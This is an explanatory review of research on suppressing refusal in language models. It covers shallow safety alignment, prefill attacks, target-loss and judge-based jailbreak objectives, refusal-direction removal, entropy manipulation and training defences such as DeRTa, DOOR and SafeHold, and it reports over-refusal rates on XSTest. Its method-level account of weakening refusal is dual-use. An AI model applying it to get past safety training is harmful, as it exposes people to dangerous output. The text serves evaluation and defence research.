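# Suppressing refusal in language models: methods, measurement and the cost to response quality

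## How a language model comes to refuse

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, and much of what people mean by a "safe" model is that it does so reliably. Refusal suppression is any method that makes refusals less likely by changing the prompt, how the model chooses each word, or the model itself. Many jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, rely on refusal suppression. A model that has stopped refusing can still give a vague or wrong answer.

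### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution.

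Suppose an operator has told a cooking assistant to withhold one cake recipe, and a user asks for it. Only four words could come first in the reply, and two of them begin a refusal. Suppose something then lowers the logits of those two words by 1 each.

| First word | Logit | Probability | Logit after the change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.0 | 0.455 | 1.0 | 0.276 |
| Unfortunately | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.0 | 0.102 |
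| Here | 1.5 | 0.276 | 1.5 | 0.455 |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The probability of a refusal falls from 0.62 to 0.38, and greedy decoding now opens with "Here". In general, lowering every refusal logit by δ multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(−δ). Whether this changes the output depends on the initial probability of a refusal. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that Llama 3 8B gave a single first token an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. The same drop of 1 would lower that probability to about 0.87, and greedy decoding would still produce a refusal.

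### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The distribution (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 0.39 nats, and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Low entropy means the model is confident. The Llama 3 8B result shows this contrast in a real model, since *SDialog* reports a much more even spread of first tokens on harmless requests.

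KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

In the cake example, let p be the distribution before the change and q the one after. The logarithm of pᵢ/qᵢ is 0.5 for each refusal word and −0.5 for each of the others, so the divergence is 0.5 × 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.38, or about 0.12 nats. That small a movement was enough to flip the reply. (Order matters: D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ.)

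### Why refusal gathers at the start of the reply

Safety training typically pairs harmful requests with example refusals that resemble one another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most replies in a safety-training dataset consist of a stock statement of refusal followed by a rationale. They then trained models on versions with one part removed. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on both parts, complied with only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest-Safe benchmark. Trained on rationales alone, it complied with 71%, while its compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed at 6% or below. So the stock statement accounts for much of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Kim and Kim argue that it ties refusal to surface features of the prompt, such as a violent-sounding verb.

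Trained models reproduce the formula closely. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful prompts under greedy decoding opened with the same four words.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models, the versions that had not yet gone through safety training. They fed both versions harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which is why the paper describes safety training as "a few tokens deep". The researchers also started a base model's reply with a stock refusal. For Llama-2-7B, this cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal used. A base model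 needs no safety training to continue a refusal that has already begun, because ordinary text continues that way.

Shallow training passes ordinary tests because the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has zero probability even if every later factor is unchanged. But in that case, if someone supplies the opening, the model is as likely to continue the answer as it was before training. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the chat models rose from almost none to more than half.

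Safety training mainly affects the start of a reply, and Qi and colleagues pointed to the data as the reason. People who write example replies don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores the model's own replies, and a model that already starts by refusing rarely generates a harmful opening to penalise.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. They proved that if the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token distribution is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.14C. The later words of a refusal follow predictably from the earlier ones, so they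 contribute little to learning. The proof is an idealisation that gets the direction of the effect right but gives little indication of its size. In the base models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening but levelled off around one half, and with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules nothing out.

Work since then has mostly confirmed the 2024 finding for standard training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that refusal rates in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss fell from nearly 100% to below 10% once the response already contained a short stretch of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate stayed high for longer, then dropped below 25%. The researchers concluded that deeper training of the usual kind only moves the point at which refusal fails. However, the models' internal activations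 still carried information about the harm, and a simple classifier reading them at the right place identified harmful continuations with more than 99.5% accuracy.

Training can make safety alignment less shallow. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 under a standard method to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as the known state of current models, but it trains a model to write an assessment before its reply. The trained and untrained versions then diverge across the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision.

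### How far the first token can stand in for the reply

Because so much depends on how a reply opens, researchers often detect refusal from the first token. This takes one step of computation instead of generating a whole reply, and it works very well on plain requests. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) classified replies using the full first-token distribution, or as much of it as was available. Across seven models, they identified refusals with an F1 score of at least 0.987, where 1 would mean no missed refusals and no false alarms. They also tested the cake example on small models, and found that telling the models to withhold a Black Forest cake recipe moved the first-token distribution towards those of refusals.

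Some harmless requests landed there too, such as one to translate a sentence the user had forgotten to include. The first token can indicate that a model is about to decline, but not why. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies models that decline because they do not know the answer, cautions more generally that a response's opening indicates what the model tends to do next but does not guarantee it.

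A single token is a cruder measure than the whole distribution. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) chose one or two typical first tokens for each model and checked them against tens of thousands of replies.

- In Llama-3.1-8B the chosen token opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies.
- In Qwen3-8B the figures were 94.4% and 0.8%.

Refusals were rare in the sample, so although these figures look excellent, a sizeable share of the replies that opened with the token were not labelled refusals. Working back from the counts, the share was about 13% for Llama and about 40% for Qwen. The labels came from matching stock phrases, so the token and the labels agree partly because of how the labels were made, and some of the apparent false alarms may be refusals whose unusual wording the matching missed.

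Jailbreaks, the relevant case here, make it harder to tell refusals from answers by their first word. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired refused requests with successful jailbroken versions of the same requests. The two replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and in 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%), so the first word can't be used to distinguish the refusal from the answer in those pairs. Such cases are concentrated in a few types of jailbreak. In one example, the reply opens with a refusal and then answers the request. In another, the answer happens to start with a word that also begins refusals.

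Even the first few tokens of a reply do not always show whether the model is refusing. Howard and colleagues checked whether the opening of a greedy reply matched a list of known refusal openings, and the check missed between 2.5% of refusals (Llama-3.1-8B) and 20.3% (Qwen2.5-7B). Most of the missed refusals deflected, pushed back, or declined in words that were not on the list, and only 4.3% started to comply before refusing.

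Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it shows only one of the replies a model might give. Howard and colleagues sampled other replies to prompts that models had refused under greedy decoding. At the highest temperature they tested, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

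The first token is an even weaker sign of refusal in reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that refusal has to be settled before the first token in an ordinary chat model, but can be settled anywhere in the chain in a reasoning model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tried to predict refusal from the first token of the chain. They scored predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On harmful and harmless prompts pooled together, predictions from the token's text scored between 0.50 and 0.60, while predictions from the model's internal state at the same position scored 0.90 or more.

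These two papers differ somewhat on how much the chain of thought affects refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding the chain of thought fixed sharply reduced the variation in whether a model refused, so the chain has a causal effect. Ri and colleagues found that 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome whether thinking was on or off. Both are probably right, with the chain mattering most on borderline prompts, which Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models an early refusal signal drops sharply at the last tokens before the answer.

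### What each level of access permits

Someone with access only to the prompt must suppress refusal indirectly, by changing the text from which the model computes its logits, but the effect can still be large. Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction about answer format, of the kind multiple-choice tests routinely include, cut the probability of Llama's refusal token from about 0.5 to about 0.05 on questions it usually refused. Evaluators can therefore suppress refusal by accident, and a multiple-choice safety test may measure what a model knows but reveal little about whether it refuses.

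Reading a model's token probabilities shows how close a prompt is to switching the reply between refusal and compliance. Commercial services often limit this access; Kainan and Zychlinski could see only the top 20 tokens for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Controlling the choice of token gives more power, because it allows token guidance, which changes the probabilities during generation, often by comparing two models. A user may also be able to write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended this to developers to control the output format. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno.

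Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this and can also change the model permanently, by training it further or by editing out the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations whose removal reduces refusal. External filters don't help here because the holder can switch them off. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that all 50 open-weight models it tested were still vulnerable when someone other than the model wrote the start of its reply.

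### Two questions for an evaluator

At every level of access, an evaluator has to find out whether the model stopped refusing and whether its answer is any good. Suppose the cooking assistant now opens with "Here" and gives a cake recipe with no flour in it. Counting refusals would record a complete success for the suppression method, even though the recipe would not produce a cake.

StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, combines a yes-or-no judgement of refusal with ratings of how specific and convincing the reply is, so a low score can mean either a refusal or a vague or unconvincing answer. A wrong answer can also score high. To check correctness, researchers can ask questions with known answers, with and without the jailbreak. The fraction of normal accuracy lost under the jailbreak is called the jailbreak tax.

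## Identifying what a refusal-suppression method rewards

Many refusal-suppression methods are automated searches that generate versions of a prompt, score each one and keep the best. The scoring rule is the method's objective. The search does nothing to improve qualities the objective leaves out, so an evaluator who knows the objective can predict which kinds of bad reply to look for. Some objectives use entropy to find the point that determines whether a model refuses. Most others reward replies that open by agreeing, contain no refusal phrases, or are labelled "unsafe" by a judge (a model or classifier).

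### Three kinds of objective

To reward an agreeing opening, a method fixes a few words, such as "Here is the recipe", and computes the target loss, which is low when the model gives those words a high probability:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the opening. A loss of zero guarantees that the model will begin with exactly those words, but not what it will write next. The objective works at all because shallow safety training makes a model likely to continue an answer that has already begun, but some replies turn harmless after the opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of opening with the intended agreement, but the rest of the reply was harmless.

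In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) added to the target loss a score that is low when a set of refusal phrases is unlikely. They reasoned that refusals are easier to target than answers because refusals resemble one another, while answers vary widely. The lowest possible score guarantees that none of the listed phrases will appear in the part of the reply that the score covers, but the model can still refuse in other words, write gibberish or give a useless answer. Across five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, success rates were 3 to 21 percentage points higher with both scores than with target loss alone. Zhou and colleagues also changed how the target loss weights its tokens, so the refusal score may not account for the whole gain.

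Judge-based objectives score whole replies. Geisler and colleagues define theirs as the average of the judge's score over all the replies the model might give:

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y)

The sum runs over every possible reply y, and R(y) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. If the judge is well calibrated, J is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply. Target loss corresponds to a special case in which the method considers only one reply, the fixed opening, and scores it 1. A perfect J guarantees that the judge would label every likely reply as unsafe, but the judge may be wrong, and a judge of harm does not necessarily check that the reply is accurate.

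The objective can change which prompt a search selects. Suppose one prompt gets the cooking assistant to agree 90% of the time, but only a fifth of those replies contain a recipe. A second prompt gets agreement 50% of the time, but four fifths of those replies contain one. A method that rewards agreement will select the first prompt. A method that uses a judge to check for a recipe would select the second, which would score 0.40 compared with 0.18 for the first.

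In experiments, attacks succeeded much more often when they scored the whole reply. Geisler and colleagues replaced the target loss in an existing attack with a judge and kept the rest the same. The success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also held the search fixed, and found that scoring the whole reply succeeded on 59% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 8% for rewarding an agreeing opening. A defence that withstands a target-loss attack may therefore still fail against one with a stronger objective.

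### Why a low target loss can mislead

Part of the problem is the averaging. Suppose a method is choosing between two prompts for the cooking assistant, and its target is an opening of ten tokens. Prompt A gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine 0.99. Prompt B gives all ten tokens 0.70. Their average losses are:

- Prompt A: (−ln 0.05 − 9 ln 0.99) / 10 ≈ (3.00 + 0.09) / 10 ≈ 0.31
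- Prompt B: −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The method keeps prompt A because its average loss is lower. Its loss on the first token is large, but this is averaged with the small losses on nine tokens that are almost certain once the first is in place. Yet the reply starts with the intended word only 5% of the time with prompt A, compared with 70% with prompt B. Under greedy decoding, prompt B produces the whole opening, because a token with a probability of 0.70 is always the most probable. Prompt A almost certainly produces something else, which is likely to be a refusal if the model was trained to refuse.

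The average correctly ranks the two prompts by how likely they are to produce the exact wording. Prompt A produces all ten tokens in order 4.6% of the time and prompt B only 2.8%, because prompt B has ten chances to depart from that wording. Most of those departures matter little, because a reply that starts "Here is" and then varies the wording is still an agreeing reply. An evaluator can see the difference by recording the first token's probability separately from the average.

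Zhou and colleagues looked for this mismatch in a pilot experiment. They sampled candidate prompts throughout a search guided by target loss and measured how many harmful requests the model answered with each one. Neither the most successful prompt overall nor the most successful of the final 50 had the lowest loss. The result for the final 50 held whether they counted successes by matching refusal phrases or with HarmBench, a trained classifier. They attribute the mismatch to the averaging, but the pilot can't show that, because with 50 candidates and noisy success rates, the prompt with the lowest loss would often not be the most successful even if loss were a fairly good guide.

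In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a better measure of how well target loss predicts whether a prompt works. They plotted target loss against success for prompts that two attack methods produced against Vicuna-13B. A high loss usually meant failure, but a low loss was much less informative, since many prompts with a loss below 0.3 also failed. Target loss predicted success with an AUROC of 0.82.

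Xie and colleagues proposed a different predictor, the reward gap. It measures how much more the model favours a harmless reply over a harmful reply to the same prompt than a reference model without safety training does. A gap at or below zero means that safety training has not shifted the model towards the harmless reply for that prompt. The reward gap had an AUROC of 0.97, but the comparison probably overstates how well it predicts success. The harmless reply was the model's own response to the unmodified request, which would usually be a refusal, and success was judged by checking the reply for refusal keywords. The gap therefore partly measures the same thing as the test. Neither figure measures the quality of the answers.

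Even when the opening is guaranteed, an attack often fails, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrefix*. They ran 800 target-loss attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand. As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful (off-topic, vague or unrealistic) replies took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then wrote the opening into the reply themselves, which reduces the target loss to zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher.

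The next table shows the outcomes of the attacks on each model, as classified by a judge that Zhu and colleagues built to detect incomplete and unfaithful replies.

| Model | Full answer | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

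Gemma-2 and Llama-2 gave full answers at almost the same low rate, but an evaluator who counted only direct refusals as failures would put the attack's success rate at 96% on Gemma-2 and 28% on Llama-2. The low rates of full answers are not good evidence that the models were safe. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with openings suited to each model, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from 14% to 80% in one setting.

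### The poor replies that still score well

Zhou et al. and Zhu et al. both collected replies that pass for successful jailbreaks without answering the request. The table below gives harmless equivalents, in which a user asks the cooking assistant for its withheld recipe. It adds two examples of incoherent text and one of a wrong answer.

| Reply | Rewarded for an agreeing opening? | Rewarded for avoiding refusal phrases? |
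|---|---|---|
| Promises the recipe, then declines to give it | Yes | Only if the refusal uses unlisted words or comes too late to count |
| Repeats "Here is the recipe for the cake" several times | Yes | Yes |
| Promises the recipe, then describes the history of the cake | Yes | Yes |
| Promises the recipe, then strings baking words together at random | Yes | Yes |
| Strings baking words together from the start | No | Yes |
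| Gives a recipe with no flour | Yes | Yes |

A careful judge should reject the first five replies, but would need to know something about baking to reject the sixth. Actual judges also accept some of the obvious failures. One reply in Zhu and colleagues' collection only restated the request. Another was a joke that took the main verb in a different sense, as if someone asked how to ice a cake and was told to put it in the freezer. Two widely used classifiers, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, labelled both replies unsafe. StrongREJECT gave the restatement 0.13 out of 1, but gave the joke 0.93. A search that used one of these judges as its objective could get high scores by producing the same kinds of failure. Such errors also inflate measured success rates. On Gemma-2, people found a success rate of about 10%, while existing judges put it as high as nearly 40%.

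Newer models gave more of these replies. Zhu and colleagues found that these models often started with the requested agreement but then failed to answer the request properly, whereas Llama-2 would have refused. The researchers suggest that developers had begun training models to correct themselves after an agreeing opening.

### Training a model to refuse in mid-answer

A method that rewards an agreeing opening depends on the model continuing as it began, so one defence is to train the model to stop partway through an answer. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first checked how often models already do this. They sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-70B-Instruct and searched the replies for words of refusal. The refusal began within the first five tokens in 441 replies and later in only two.

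Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses examples that contain a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. It minimises the sum of two losses:

L = −ln p(r | q, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ ln p(refusal word | q, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The term on the left trains the model to produce the whole refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random. The sum on the right trains it to produce a refusal word as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. In the cake example, the left-hand term might train the model to continue "Here is the recipe. Beat three" with a full refusal. The right-hand term would reward a refusal word after "Here", after "Here is", and so on to the end of the recipe. Neither term rewards the model for producing the harmful answer.

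Yuan and colleagues compared DeRTa with ordinary safety training under six kinds of attack and labelled the replies by hand. The average attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 8.8% on Llama-3-70B and from 79.1% to 8.7% on Mixtral 8×7B. Average scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed, going from 81.9 to 81.4 for Llama and from 70.0 to 70.3 for Mixtral. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned heavily, DeRTa cut attack success from 34.9% to 2.2%, but the average score dropped more, from 89.3 to 87.0.

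The right-hand term, which covers every position, provides most of the protection against harder attacks. One such attack hides the request in a code-completion task, so that the harmful content emerges only as the model writes. On Llama-3-70B, this attack succeeded 86% of the time after ordinary training, 88% after training with the left-hand term alone, 28% with the right-hand term alone, and 21.5% with both.

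A refusal partway through an answer is little use if the harmful part comes first. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues counted any reply with a harmful step as a failure, even if a refusal followed. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so when the model refused, it nearly always did so before giving a harmful step. But about half of its refusals came later than the very start of the reply, compared with a fifth under ordinary training. An evaluator who reads only the first few tokens will miss many of these refusals and wrongly record the attacks as successful.

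Over-refusal was a more serious problem. On XSTest, DeRTa raised the refusal rate of Llama-3-70B from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added examples came from XSTest, and the remaining XSTest examples were used for testing, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of borderline requests.

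### Giving extra weight to the words that matter

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, started from a weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a common training method that shows a model a preferred reply and a rejected one, and widens the gap between their probabilities. The strength of each update depends on this weight:

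rₕ^β / (rₛ^β + rₕ^β)

Here rₛ is the safe reply's probability divided by its probability before training, rₕ is the same ratio for the harmful reply, and β is a setting that Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the weight is 0.5. If training then makes the harmful reply a hundred times less likely and leaves the safe reply unchanged, the weight drops to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. At that weight DPO barely updates the model, even though the model is no more likely to refuse than before training.

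Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) uses a loss with two parts. The first trains the model to refuse after the beginning of a harmful answer, as DeRTa does, and its push towards refusal never shrinks. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the original model, and eases off as that answer becomes rare. Zhao and colleagues also trained on harmless examples to protect ordinary performance.

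The weighted version, W-DOOR, gives some words of the refusal more influence than others. It compares the original model with one that has had preference training for safety, and weights each token by

wₜ = (p_safe / p_original)^(1/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights vary. Suppose the safer model gives the word "cannot" a probability of 0.8 at some point in a reply and the original model gives it 0.1. With τ = 5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the weight is 8^0.2, or about 1.5. A word that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1. The model therefore learns most from the words that turn an answer into a refusal.

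Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Search rewarding an agreeing opening | Multi-turn attack | HellaSwag accuracy | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Refusals after harmful openings only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
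| DPO with harmful openings | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 40.4% |

Most of the improvement against supplied openings came from training on refusals that follow them, which Qi and colleagues had proposed in 2024. DOOR and the weighting brought a further, smaller gain. W-DOOR kept almost all of Llama's HellaSwag accuracy, but Gemma-2-2B's fell from 53.6% to 50.7%, and both models refused slightly more often on XSTest. None of the DOOR variants did well against multi-turn attacks, which build up to the harmful request over several messages. Zhao and colleagues note that their training data contained no long conversations.

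The automated search column needs particular caution because that search rewards responses that open by agreeing. Circuit breakers look excellent at 4.5%, but Geisler and colleagues broke the same kind of defence half the time when a judge supplied the objective. The 9.3% for DOOR and W-DOOR could also rise with such an objective.

### Later work on sustained refusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) extends this kind of training. It also trains models to refuse after a harmful opening, but randomly removes the refusal direction from their activations during training so that refusal depends less on that direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies the decision, and preference training. They wanted refusal that did not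 depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability and could be corrected with small edits, but no method achieved all three.

A refusal can also fail after it has started. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and then measured the probability that it would open with a refusal. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 of 110 harmful requests, but in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. In a model that someone has tampered with, a high probability of refusal at the first token is therefore no more reliable than a high probability of agreement.

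Their defence, SafeHold, keeps the model's first-token distribution close to the original's during fine-tuning, and also trains the model on every word of a set of complete refusals. Averaged over several models and tests, attack success was 72 percentage points lower than after fine-tuning with no defence, and the models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests on XSTest. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, were 10 points higher than without the defence. Using both parts worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. SafeHold only works if the company that provides the model runs the fine-tuning, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

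## Using entropy to find where refusal is decided

Entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token distribution is. It tends to be low during a refusal because safety-trained models refuse in stock phrases. Some researchers average entropy over a whole reply to distinguish refusals from harmful answers. Others examine individual token positions to find where the model could still either refuse or comply.

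### Entropy averaged over a reply

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, calculated the mean per-token entropy of each reply:

H̄(o | q) = (1/T) Σₜ H(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the prompt, o is the reply and T is the number of tokens in the reply. Each term in the sum is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution just before it produces token t. The formula doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a refusal and a memorized nursery rhyme would both get low values.

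The researchers made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models and compared the safe replies with the harmful ones.

| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap | Accuracy of the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 74% |

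The last column is calculated from a statistic in the paper, D, which is the largest difference between the shares of safe and harmful replies below any one entropy cut-off. With equal numbers of safe and harmful replies, the best cut-off classifies (1 + D)/2 of them correctly. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the best cut-off would get about a third of replies wrong, although Shen and colleagues call the gap a reliable signal. A cut-off chosen for one model would not suit another, since the safe replies of Qwen2.5-3B have almost as much entropy as the harmful replies of Qwen2.5-7B.

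The researchers' explanation is that safety training concentrates probability on a small set of refusal templates, while a jailbreak pushes the model into unfamiliar text. They conclude that models "know" when they should refuse. But stock phrases may simply be more predictable than detailed answers, whatever the subject. A long answer about cake might have as much entropy as a harmful one. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because most safe replies to a jailbreak are refusals. The safe and harmful replies also follow different prompts, and the prompts that worked may be the ones that confused the model most.

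### Entropy at single positions

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*. They found that high-entropy tokens determine whether the model refuses. Raising uncertainty at those tokens can weaken refusal, and the researchers held the other positions steady to protect the quality of the reply.

This and the low entropy of refusals in *Safety Instincts* can both be true, because average entropy can be low even when entropy at one token is high. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, with an entropy of 2.0 nats at the first and 0.3 at each of the others. The mean is (2.0 + 39 × 0.3) / 40, or about 0.34 nats, which is lower than the average for safe replies from any of the four models. The first token, where the model might have done something else, contributes only 0.05 nats to the mean.

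Kim and Kim calculate the entropy of only the first token. This would catch the peak in the example but miss a refusal decided later, as often happens in models trained to refuse mid-answer.

Shen and colleagues also sorted individual tokens by function and found that words describing a risk had the lowest entropy, while words signalling willingness to help had the highest. This fits the 2026 result quite well. In text-only models too, uncertainty is highest at the words that move a reply towards compliance, although this doesn't show that those words decide the outcome.

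High entropy alone doesn't mark a decision about refusal, because a model can also be unsure how to phrase something. In the cake example from the first section, the four possible opening words have probabilities of 0.455 (Sorry), 0.167 (Unfortunately), 0.276 (Here) and 0.102 (Start). Their entropy is 1.245 nats, which splits exactly into two parts:

- 0.663 nats for whether the reply refuses, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38
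- 0.582 nats for which word it uses, once that is settled

Nearly half of the uncertainty is therefore about wording. Entropy can also miss a change from refusal to answer. In the example, lowering both refusal logits by 1 made "Here" the most probable word and turned the refusal into an answer, but the entropy stayed at 1.245 nats because the change only swapped the probabilities between the words. KL divergence does detect the change, at 0.12 nats.

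The two findings are compatible but may not describe the same mechanism. One comes from text-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the other from models that also take images as input. A direct test would record both measures on the same replies, then generate many continuations from each high-entropy position and count how often the model refuses. The positions that matter for refusal would be those where the count depends on which token comes next.

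### Why extra uncertainty damages a reply

Most tokens in a coherent reply have few acceptable alternatives. After "Preheat the", almost any word other than "oven" spoils the recipe. If the model samples an acceptable token 99.9% of the time at each position in a 100-token recipe, the whole recipe comes out right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If extra uncertainty lowers the figure for each token to 97%, that probability drops to about 5%. Greedy decoding can withstand more added uncertainty, because its output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable one. After such an error, the model generates the rest of the reply with the wrong token in its context.

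*High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how large the damage can be. The researchers altered images to make models less certain during harmless tasks. One condition aimed to raise entropy at every position in the output, and another only at the 20% of positions where it was already highest. The table shows accuracy on questions about images. Normal accuracy is calculated from the relative drop the paper reports.

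| Model | Normal accuracy | Entropy raised everywhere | Entropy raised at a fifth of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 85% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

The three models lost 96%, 96% and 84% of their normal accuracy when entropy was raised everywhere. The jailbreak tax is calculated the same way, though these questions involved no jailbreak. Image captioning also fell sharply, with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, dropping by about 0.9 on all three models.

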